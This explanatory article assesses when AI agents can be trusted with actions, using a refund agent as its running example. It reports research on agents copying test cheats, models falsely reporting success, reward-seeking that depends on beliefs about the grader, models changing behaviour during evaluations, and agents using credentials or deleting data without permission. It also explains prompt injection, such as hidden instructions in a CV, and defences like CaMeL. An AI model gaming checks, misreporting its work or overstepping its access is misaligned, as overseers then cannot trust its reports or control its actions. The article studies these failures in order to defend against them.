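Adding checks doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they may fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10%. For the company, a different kind of check may help more than another model. For example, a short program can block any refund larger than the original payment without interpreting the refund policy, so it can't fail by misreading the policy.

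Shared errors can also distort the error rates that companies measure. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models tends to overstate the accuracy of those weaker than itself, because it marks an answer correct when it would have made the same mistake. A company that uses a model to grade its agent's tests should have people grade a sample too.

Gorbett and colleagues devised a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The company could ask both models whether two records belong to the same customer and, separately, whether they belong to different customers. If both models say yes to both questions, both have made a mistake. This gives a minimum rate of shared error, but it misses cases where both models give consistent but wrong answers. In one comparison, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the researchers could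 show that at least 11% were false using only the paired questions.

The researchers also trained a detector on the models' internal activity. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but about 65% of the time on new kinds. The detector is useful for deciding which cases a person should review first, but not for approving refunds.

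### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up errors from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade the tricks that would pass the test, but an honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated.

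Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. In this case, contact between agents raised the average error rate and made errors happen together, so a company that tested its agents one at a time would misjudge both the error rate and how often errors coincide.

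Rejecting the cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw those cheats then cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission and that they also learn a working method from the record. The second effect would explain why agents copied even rejected cheats.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which nothing was labelled as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in networks with warnings from honest agents and 30% in networks without warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat.

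The results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so choosing a particular supplier doesn't guarantee that agents won't copy cheats. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so we don't know how often agents copy cheats in ordinary use.

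The company's refund agents could plausibly repeat each other's mistakes if they look up how other agents handled similar requests. One mistaken refund that nobody reversed could become a precedent for hundreds more. The company should test its agents together, with the shared records they will use at work, and remove known mistakes from those records instead of just marking them as wrong.

### Errors that keep falling on the same people

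Suppose an agent prepares 10,000 customers' bills each month and gets 1% wrong. If the errors are random, about 11% of customers will get at least one wrong bill in a year, and only about two people will get more than two. But if the agent always fails on the same 100 customers, perhaps because they have two-part surnames, those people will get a wrong bill every month. The total will be 100 every month, which is also the average for random errors, so a company watching for unusually bad months will never see one. The only clue in the totals is that they don't vary, whereas independent errors would give them a standard deviation of about 10.

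Kim and colleagues measured something similar in hiring. They had 20 models rate 60 real CVs against job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a model chosen at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen independently, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Each firm interviewed a quarter of applicants either way, so no firm could have detected the difference from its own numbers.

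This experiment measured whether every firm rejected the same applicants, not whether those rejections were mistakes. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and careful human recruiters would have rejected them too. But when a model wrongly rejects somebody, applying elsewhere is less likely to help if other firms' models make the same mistake.

To find such errors, a company has to check results for each group separately, and small groups need extra testing. If 1% of customers have two-part surnames, a random test of 1,000 bills will include about ten of theirs. Even if all ten are correct, the error rate for that group could be as high as 26%. The company should also count errors per customer, since the people affected may have something in common that nobody thought to test.

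## Step four: ask whether attackers or training select the errors

As the merger example showed, a measured error rate holds only while the agent keeps getting the same mix of inputs. Someone who profits from the agent's mistakes will deliberately change that mix.

Suppose an odd wording makes the company's agent pay a $50 refund that it doesn't owe, and one request in a million happens to contain that wording. At 100,000 requests a year, the company loses $50 about once a decade. Then somebody discovers the wording and sends it 400 times in one day. The agent pays every time, and the company loses $20,000. The agent hasn't changed, and its measured error rate was accurate.

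To put this formally, let $D(x)$ be the share of ordinary requests that are $x$, and let $f(x)$ be the chance that the agent fails on $x$. A test on ordinary requests estimates

$$\sum_x D(x)f(x)$$

An attacker can ignore $D$ and keep sending the request with the highest $f(x)$. This can work even when that value is low. If a request succeeds 5% of the time, sixty attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

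The attacker has to find the request first. Random guessing would take a million attempts on average, or $10,000 at one cent each. But an attacker who can see how the agent responds doesn't need to guess at random, and can practise on other products that use the same model. A weakness found in one product may work against every company that runs the model.

So the company needs to know who can write something the agent will read, and what they could gain from an error. The measured error rate is still a fair guide if only the company's own staff can do this and none of them would benefit, but not if the agent reads a public inbox.

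### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

The best-known attack of this kind is prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes it as placing instructions in outside content to make a model do something the user didn't ask for. For example, a job applicant might hide a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the application. The applicant doesn't need access to the system as long as it reads the CV.

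That example comes from David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who explains the cause in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types a database command into an input, such as a web form, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they predict the next token from all the text they are given, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can train a model to prioritise their instructions, or mark outside text as data, but both methods only make an attack less likely to work.

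The damage depends on what the agent can reach. The most exposed tasks combine untrusted input, private data and the power to act:

| Task | Whose text the agent reads | Private data within reach | What an attacker could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise internal meetings | Staff, and any outside guest | What people said in the meeting | A misleading summary |
| Draft replies for a clerk | Any customer | That customer's record | A bad draft, if the clerk doesn't notice |
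| Send replies and pay refunds | Any customer | All customers' records | Leaked records and repeated refunds |
| Delete duplicate entries | Anyone whose details are in the database | The whole database | Deleted tables |

The exposure in the last row comes from the fields that customers fill in, some of which the agent reads when it tidies the database. A delivery note, for example, can contain any text. A company could easily overlook this exposure because nobody sends messages to that agent.

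Prompt injection also changes how the company should use its exposure estimates. Chance errors were very unlikely to cost it the full $20,000 in one day, but an attacker would aim for that amount. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could do as much damage as someone with direct access to the agent's tools.

### Can anyone eliminate it?

In official guidance, David C writes that it is very possible prompt injection will never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and advises against using a language model where the system can't tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI wrote that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of the security organisation OWASP still called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026).

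*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks because of their wider risks. Taken literally, this advice would stop the company's agent from reading customer records.

Filters that look for suspicious text give less protection than their test scores suggest. If a filter blocks 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. David C is wary of lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword a message in endless ways. OpenAI says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of deception used on people. A message that gives a plausible reason for an unusual request may contain no suspicious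 phrase.

Developers can search for weaknesses before attackers do. An automated search inside OpenAI found a new class of prompt injections against the agent in its Atlas browser, and the company then retrained the model and strengthened its safeguards. Such a search is much better evidence than a random test because it looks for the highest $f(x)$ instead of the average. But even if the search finds nothing, an attacker with more time or a better idea may still succeed.

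### Separating the plan from the data

David C recommends safeguards that contain no language model and limit what the system can do, however thoroughly an attacker has confused it. A prominent example is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend CaMeL, describes how the original works.

CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model reads the user's trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. The quarantined model reads the untrusted material and picks out the values the plan needs, but it can't use tools. An ordinary program then carries out the plan. It labels every value to control how the system may use it, and before each tool call it checks the labels against policies written in code.

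Suppose a clerk asks the agent to handle a customer's emailed refund request. The plan might be to find the order number and amount in the email, look up the order and refund the original card. If the email also contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to a stranger, the agent doesn't send it, because the plan has no such step and the quarantined model can't add one.

The hidden text can still change the values that the quarantined model extracts, for example by supplying somebody else's order number. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that separating the two models doesn't by itself protect the data that passes through the plan. Policies are needed for that. A policy could, for instance, block any refund unless the order belongs to the person who sent the email.

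*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with these policy checks turned off, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. Two more attacks succeeded on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model had written a plan that would carry out whatever the file asked for, which defeated the purpose of separating the models. With the checks turned on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Another system in the same comparison, Randori, had nearly perfect security without that loss, so the trade-off may not be permanent.

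CaMeL also roughly doubles the number of model calls, and a task that involves reading ten emails can take more than ten seconds longer, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). Reusing plans and replacing some model calls with simple programs can cut token use and delay by up to half. Developers also have to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the privileged model writes its plan before seeing any results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) treats this as a modest, one-off job.

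Writing the policies is harder. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) notes that defences like CaMeL guarantee only that the agent obeys rules somebody already specified, and asks where those rules should come from. Most users can't judge which permissions are dangerous. Some requests also leave a rule nothing to enforce. If a user asks the agent to make whatever payment an attached invoice specifies, an attacker can change the payment by altering the invoice, without breaking any separation between plan and data. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independently designed systems all had trouble with such cases, and regards them as a limit of the whole approach.

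A design like this is promising for the company's refunds, because every refund follows nearly the same plan and a few short rules cover what the agent must never do. An agent that answers any customer question would need a new plan each time and far more rules, and the company would be much less likely to get them all right.

### Errors that survive training

Training an agent to satisfy a grader can also select errors, without any attacker. Training removes the errors the grader penalises and leaves the ones it misses.

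Suppose an early version of the summarising agent gets 10% of summaries wrong. In 8% it makes obvious mistakes, such as naming the wrong speaker, and in the other 2% it leaves out an objection. The grader catches all the obvious mistakes and none of the omissions. After training, the obvious mistakes fall to 0.1% and the omissions stay at 2%, so the true error rate has fallen from 10% to 2.1%. But the same grader that used to catch 80% of the agent's errors now catches about 5%.

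The omissions could also become more common. If the grader gives higher scores to summaries that read smoothly, and leaving out the objections makes them smoother, training will reward the agent for leaving them out. The measured error rate would keep falling while the true rate rose.

A worker and its checker can share errors by accident if they are similar models. But training a worker to pass the checker selects for errors the checker misses, even if the checker is a completely different kind of system. A company that repeatedly rewrites its agent's instructions until an AI grader passes the work selects for such errors too, without training a model. The simplest protection is to keep one check whose results the company never uses to adjust the agent, such as a monthly sample that a person compares with the recordings.

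A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards. Such a model is hard to identify because it behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

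The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Then both copies did a coding task that forced them to choose between finishing it and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
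|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version that expected a reward for honesty kept its promise 91% of the time, so a developer who tested only that version would have thought it fairly trustworthy.

The tendency to follow the grader also rose on average across 14 coding tests that involved harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though the trend was stronger on some tests than others. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and it identified the right target each time on short programming tasks. They also found that training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

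We can't tell from these results how often the released o3 behaves this way, because the versions studied had no safety training. The study also limits its claims to the kinds of coding task it tested. But it shows that a model's good behaviour can depend on what it expects a grader to reward, and that this dependence can grow during ordinary training.

In the extreme case, an agent would recognise tests and behave well only during them. Its test results would be the same whether its error rate in real use was 0.01% or 50%, so even 7.2 million error-free trials would provide no evidence about that rate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations. Measuring errors in real work avoids part of this problem, but a company can do that only where it can tolerate the errors.

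### When AI agents research AI safety

Some AI developers hope to use agents for alignment research, with each generation helping researchers find out whether the next is safe to deploy. This research consists of many small tasks that look low-stakes, but their results inform a deployment decision that may be irreversible.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this could go badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't "scheming", meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. That involves hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a good score on an honesty test implies about how a model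 would behave when it could do serious harm, which nobody can safely test directly.

Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why agents' mistakes may be worse. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so those that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", and so reveal its purpose to the model that takes it. Some of the agents' arguments may be beyond human understanding. And agents that share weights, training and data may make more similar mistakes than a group of human researchers would. (The sheer volume of research adds to the difficulty, since reviewers will have to hurry.)

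Even error-free research could lead to the wrong decision. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how agents behave. Suppose that before anyone reads the papers, there is a 50% chance that the agent is scheming. Each paper is certain to report a reassuring result if it isn't, and has a 50% chance of doing so if it is. If the papers were independent and all ten were reassuring, the probability of scheming would fall to about 0.1%.

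Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers will be reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and a thousand more papers based on the same theory would hardly change it. An assessment that treated the papers as independent would understate the risk by a factor of more than 90. If reviewers are less inclined to question results they hoped for, undetected errors in the papers could make the assessment even more overconfident.

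In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that here developers might discover the mistake only after they had deployed a dangerous system. They see two ways to train agents for these tasks. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over, but developers would need a way to confirm that it had. The other is to break a judgement into parts that people can check, but existing methods for this don't include a way to recombine the parts when their uncertainties are correlated.

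The paper argues its case without measuring how often reviewers miss agents' errors compared with those of human researchers. It does cite evidence that current models cheat on difficult work. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. The paper acknowledges that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

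### What automated researchers have achieved

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported that agents could already do one kind of alignment research well. The study covered ten known faults in AI models, including deception, following injected instructions, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train it out of a small model. Each attempt got about half an hour of training on one GPU.

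The researchers designed the experiment with the selection of errors in mind. The agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five tests at once, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. The agents never saw the test questions. A separate program checked that the model hadn't become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and other AI models inspected the agents' code for forbidden shortcuts. The researchers also held back one test that the agents didn't know about, and ran conversations designed to provoke the fault.

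On all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on the hidden test. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly all the provoked conversations went better too. When the agents had only one test to improve, the results did not generalise, as one would expect if the agents had been exploiting that test's weaknesses.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it. The hidden test and the provoked conversations are therefore better evidence than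 the winning scores.

Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit that covered the ten faults. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance. Others imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan, and the researchers excluded all of them. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge agents that ran on the same model. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

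### Where the two papers disagree

The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues, accept that their results may not extend to hard-to-supervise research, and give this as a reason for choosing faults that existing tests can measure. They also concede that the tests are only proxies for a model's behavior in use. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to do this sort of work in the early stages of automation.

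They disagree about how much of the difficulty a good set of tests removes. Chen and colleagues regard the work as comparatively safe to automate because tests chosen in advance, rather than anyone's open-ended judgement, determine whether a method works. Bowkis and colleagues think the difficulty is in judging what a test result shows about a model's alignment, and that this difficulty remains however well the model scores. The study can't settle this because it measured success with tests and simulated conversations. It also didn't check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning, the kind of training during which o3 increasingly followed its grader.

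The disagreement matters in practice once agents begin to design the tests. In the study, people chose the faults and the agents never controlled the scoring. But some faults have no test yet, and Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that would automatically turn a few examples of a new fault into an evaluation. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in an agent-designed test would affect all the research that relied on it. A laboratory can tolerate many bad training methods if a sound hidden test exposes them, but it could approve a dangerous model if the hidden test has the same flaw.

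## Step five: decide whether a failure is understood well enough

If an action fails any of the first four steps, a low error rate is not enough to justify giving it to the agent. The company also has to understand how the agent could fail and what will prevent it. Investigators can nearly always learn more about a failure, so the company needs a way to decide when they know enough.

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds robotic spacecraft, have to decide this before a launch. NASA's *Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports* describes how they rate each failure they find. An effect rating of 1 means that the failure would hardly matter in flight, 2 that it would significantly degrade the mission, and 3 that it would cause major degradation or a catastrophe. The engineers ignore any backup equipment when they choose this rating. A separate rating covers the cause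 and the correction:

| Rating | Do engineers know the cause? | Are they sure the fix works? | Red flag if the effect is 2 or 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | Yes |

The project manager must sign every red-flag report, which includes the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. Fewer than 5% of reports get a red flag, so managers can concentrate on those.

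For a serious failure, the flag depends only on the fix. Suppose a spacecraft's radio cuts out during a test. If engineers can't find the cause but replace the radio with a different model and are sure the problem won't return, the manager doesn't have to sign. If they know a cracked joint caused the problem but can't repair it properly, the manager has to sign. This suits a manager whose main concern is whether the spacecraft will work.

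The weak point is rating 2, because it is hard to be sure of a fix for an unknown problem. JPL's definition requires only that the fix prevent the observed symptom. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center used the same red-flag rule in the 1990s, and NASA's *Pre-Flight Problem/Failure Reporting Procedures* (1996) contradicts itself on whether a failure rated 2 can recur. Its table of ratings says that it might, but its instructions for filling in the form say that it can't.

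Goddard's later handbook, *Guideline for Forming and Operating Failure Review Boards and Anomaly Review Boards* (Leitner, 2019), closes this gap. It gives a red flag to any significant failure if engineers can't determine or correct its root cause, can't reproduce it, or have no evidence of it beyond the first observation. The failure keeps its flag even if they are confident in the fix.

### The Comet and the Challenger

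In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up near the island of Elba and killed all 35 people on board. The airline stopped flying its Comets while the manufacturer, de Havilland, modified them. According to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a history by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the changes covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested", including engine fires, gusts and fatigue in the wings. Nobody considered fatigue in the fuselage, where repeated pressurisation can gradually crack the metal. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

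Anyone who trusted the modifications could have rated the Elba failure a 2 on JPL's scale, which would not have raised a red flag. Goddard's rule would have raised one because nobody knew the cause.

De Havilland had reasons for ruling out fatigue in the fuselage. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) explains that the company and its regulator believed a cabin that survived double its working pressure undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service. In 1953 de Havilland also pressurised a test cabin 16,000 times before it cracked, and the company expected a Comet to make 10,000 flights.

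But de Havilland had already used that cabin for the double-pressure test, which had made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue. The aircraft that carried passengers had never been through this test. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900. A company can make a similar mistake by testing its agent on a copy of its systems that lacks the stray credentials in the real ones.

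After the Naples crash, investigators put a Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised it to simulate flights. It had made 1,230 real flights and failed at the corner of a window after another 1,830 simulated ones. They then used a scale model to work out where the first pieces of the Elba aircraft should have fallen. Within hours of searching there, they recovered a section of the fuselage with clear signs of fatigue. This was strong evidence for their explanation, because they had used it to predict where the wreckage would be. A minister told Parliament that the court could give no positive answer for the Naples crash, whose wreckage was too deep to salvage (Hansard, 1955).

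The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Gas had also eroded O-rings on earlier flights, but those shuttles returned safely.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, examined NASA's reasoning in an appendix to the commission's report. On one earlier flight, an O-ring had eroded to a third of its radius. Experiments had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all. "Erosion was a clue that something was wrong," he wrote. Its depth varied from flight to flight and nobody understood why, so they couldn't be sure it would stop at a third the next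 time.

NASA had a formula that matched the past erosion but didn't explain it. Its engineers had fitted part of the formula to scattered data, in which some measurements were twice as high as the curve and others half as high.

The safe flights were still evidence, but weak. By the calculation behind the rule of three, 24 successful flights put a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the chance of losing a shuttle, even if conditions never change. Feynman reported that some NASA managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000.

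Suppose the company's agent has tried to delete a live table five times, and a clerk has refused permission each time. The company should record five failures of the agent, even though the safeguard worked. It should rate their effect as if there had been no clerk, just as JPL ignores backup equipment when it rates the effect of a failure.

### Which rule suits an AI agent?

JPL's rule works badly for an agent if the fix blocks only one form of the failure. Suppose the agent deletes a live table, and the company then blocks the delete-table command. The block is easy to test, so the failure gets a rating of 2 and nobody has to sign. But the agent had mistaken the live database for the test one. A week later it makes the same mistake and overwrites 4,000 customers' addresses with test data.

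Something like this seems to have happened with Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes sent emails or used login credentials without permission. *when the evaluator becomes the evaluated a critical analysis*, a LessWrong post about Anthropic's own assessment of the model, objects that Anthropic listed these actions without investigating why they occurred. Anthropic changed the instructions in Claude Code to prevent them, but according to the post this did not work when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface.

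Goddard's rule would flag such cases, but it would also put a red flag on nearly every serious failure, because a company can rarely determine why a language model made a particular choice. A manager who has to sign every red flag may stop reading them carefully.

A reasonable compromise is to accept an unknown cause only if the fix prevents the harm by every route the agent could take. If the company replaces the agent's password with one that can only read data, the agent can't use it to delete or overwrite anything. Cursor found another credential at PocketOS, so the company also has to check that its agent can't do the same. The agent may still confuse the two databases, and could tell a customer about an order that exists only in the test data. This confusion should have its own report and effect rating.

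Goddard's requirement that engineers reproduce a failure is harder to meet with an agent, because its actions can vary by chance. If a failure recurs in 1% of replays, engineers need about 300 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it again. The replays also have to match the original conditions. Leitner advises stopping work after a failure and recording the state of everything before anyone starts troubleshooting. For an agent, that means saving the model version, its instructions, its settings, every tool's output and a copy of the data. If the supplier has since withdrawn that version of the model, the company may never be able to reproduce the failure.

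### A scale of understanding

Under both NASA rules, a cause is either known or unknown, but a company usually understands a failure only in part. The scale below has four levels, each of which requires the ones before it. It is an original proposal, not an established standard.

| Level | What investigators have to show |
|---|---|
| 1. Reproducible | The failure recurs at a measurable rate when they recreate the original conditions |
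| 2. Trigger known | Changing one condition makes the failure appear or disappear |
| 3. Mechanism known | Their account of how the trigger causes the failure correctly predicts what happens in cases they haven't tried |
| 4. Fix verified on new cases | The fix prevents the failure in cases they didn't use to develop it, without causing other serious failures |

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reach the second level automatically. An AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt, and measures how often the behaviour occurs before and after the edit. In one case, the model Gemma was explaining a short program with a function for choosing random numbers. The function's inputs were called "max" and "min", but it didn't use them as a maximum and minimum. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses.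 When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma gave the wrong range in only one of 30, so the misleading names were the trigger. An investigation like this costs about one or two dollars.

In another of their cases, a model made up a file name when it called a tool. The investigator traced this to an instruction to respond with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing. The failure's trigger is known, and the failure is reproducible because the researchers investigated only behaviour that occurred in at least 30% of responses.

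A plausible explanation is that the instruction left the model no permitted way to report a missing file. If so, the model should also invent missing dates and order numbers. It should stop inventing details if developers add a permitted "information missing" reply, even if they keep the instruction. If it still invents file names after that change, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. To verify the fix, the developers would have to test other tools and other kinds of missing information. With the same fault, the company's refund agent might invent an order number when a customer forgets to include one and send the money to somebody else.

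Knowing the trigger can also greatly reduce the number of trials needed. For the database, the company needed 7.2 million clean trials to support a failure rate of 1 in 2.4 million. Suppose its engineers find that one kind of deletion happens only during an interrupted backup, which coincides with one change in 10,000. They can then test the fix only on changes made during interrupted backups. The agent may fail on at most one in 240 of these changes, and 720 different clean cases would be enough to show this. Those cases provide no evidence about deletions with other causes, and the engineers would have to redo the calculation if interrupted backups became more common.

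Karvonen and colleagues' method is less useful for failures this rare. They ran each version of a prompt only 30 times, which works for behaviour that occurs in most responses. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 runs, the company would need thousands of runs to tell whether an edit had removed it, unless it first found conditions that made the failure more common.

### Faults in the surrounding software

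An agent consists of a model and ordinary software that passes information to the model, runs its commands and stores its results. Engineers can often diagnose a fault in that software by reading the code, changing a line and testing the change.

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied 385 faults from 40 open-source projects for building or running agents. The most common root cause, with 101 cases, was a mismatch between the data one component produced and the format another expected. Changes in outside software libraries caused another 79. Only 24 faults showed up as strange behaviour by the agent, such as repeating steps or ignoring its role, and the researchers traced half of those to how the software kept track of the agent's state.

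Shah and colleagues' study doesn't show that most agent failures have causes engineers can find, because they sampled closed reports and accepted fixes and removed reports of problems that nobody could reproduce. Most of the faults came from the frameworks developers use to build agents, and only 37 came from finished applications. Of the 145 developers they surveyed, 84% said the classification covered the faults they had encountered, though some suggested adding semantic failures, where the software accepts output that means the wrong thing.

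These software faults can still do serious damage. In one project, the program failed to report errors when deleting data. An agent working with such a program could treat a failed deletion as successful and base its next ten actions on that mistake.

The deletion of PocketOS's database had causes in both the model and the systems around it. The model misused a credential, but the credential was too powerful, Railway's system deleted the data instantly, and the backups were stored in the wrong place. Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the surrounding network and governance. They note that one severe incident can involve all four. PocketOS couldn't retrain the model, but it and Railway could understand and correct the other faults.

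### Can AI find the cause?

Reading through hundreds of an agent's actions to find a mistake is slow, so companies would like AI to do it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that agents can fail silently, so there is often no crash or error message to start from.

AI is getting better at finding where a task went wrong. *FALAT* (Rafi and Kim, 2026) identified the decisive step in 46% of failures on automatically generated tasks and 29% on harder, hand-crafted ones. By October, *DeFA* (2026) reported up to 53% on one benchmark and more than 66% on a newer one. On the newer benchmark, however, it identified the right kind of failure only 34–41% of the time. The company's engineers can use a tool like this to decide which part of a record to read first, but they will often have to work out what to fix themselves.

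An AI diagnosis may also change when it is rerun. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) had AI agents diagnose 35 simulated IT incidents three times each. An ordinary agent running Gemini 3 Flash found 94% of the faulty components in at least one run, but only 74% in at least two of the three. With GPT-5.1, the figures were 23% and 11%. The agents usually failed because they never looked at the relevant evidence, and the order in which they looked at things strongly affected their conclusions.

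The researchers then used an ordinary program to decide what to examine next, while the model judged one component at a time and revised its judgement when it learned more about a neighbouring component. With this method, GPT-5.1 found 91% of the faulty components in at least one run and 89% in most runs. When the researchers instead told the ordinary agent to follow the same procedure, the share of faulty components it found in most runs fell to 3%.

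Jha and colleagues give an example of why the revisions matter. A flash sale sends extra traffic through a chain of services until the database runs out of memory. The database looks like the cause, so an operator restarts it, but the memory fills up again. Preventing the next crash requires tracing the traffic back to the sale.

Their method infers a cause from records without changing anything, because experiments on a live system can be risky. The company can usually test the cause by replaying the failure in a copy of the system. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes DoVer, an existing tool that changes something partway through a failed task and checks whether the failure disappears. If the engineers correct the table name at step 12 and the agent no longer deletes the wrong table, they have much better evidence that the name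 caused the failure than any number of matching AI diagnoses would provide.

### What a model's reasoning and internal activity reveal

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but that reasoning may omit what influenced them, so it may not explain a failure. Researchers have tested this by planting a hint, such as a suggested answer, in a question and checking whether the model mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such a hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025.

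*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. A model can hardly work through a long calculation without writing down intermediate results, but it can choose between two refund amounts and then write a justification. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also argues that the difficulty of the task matters. For the company's agent, the reasoning behind a complicated database change may therefore be more informative than the reasoning behind a simple one.

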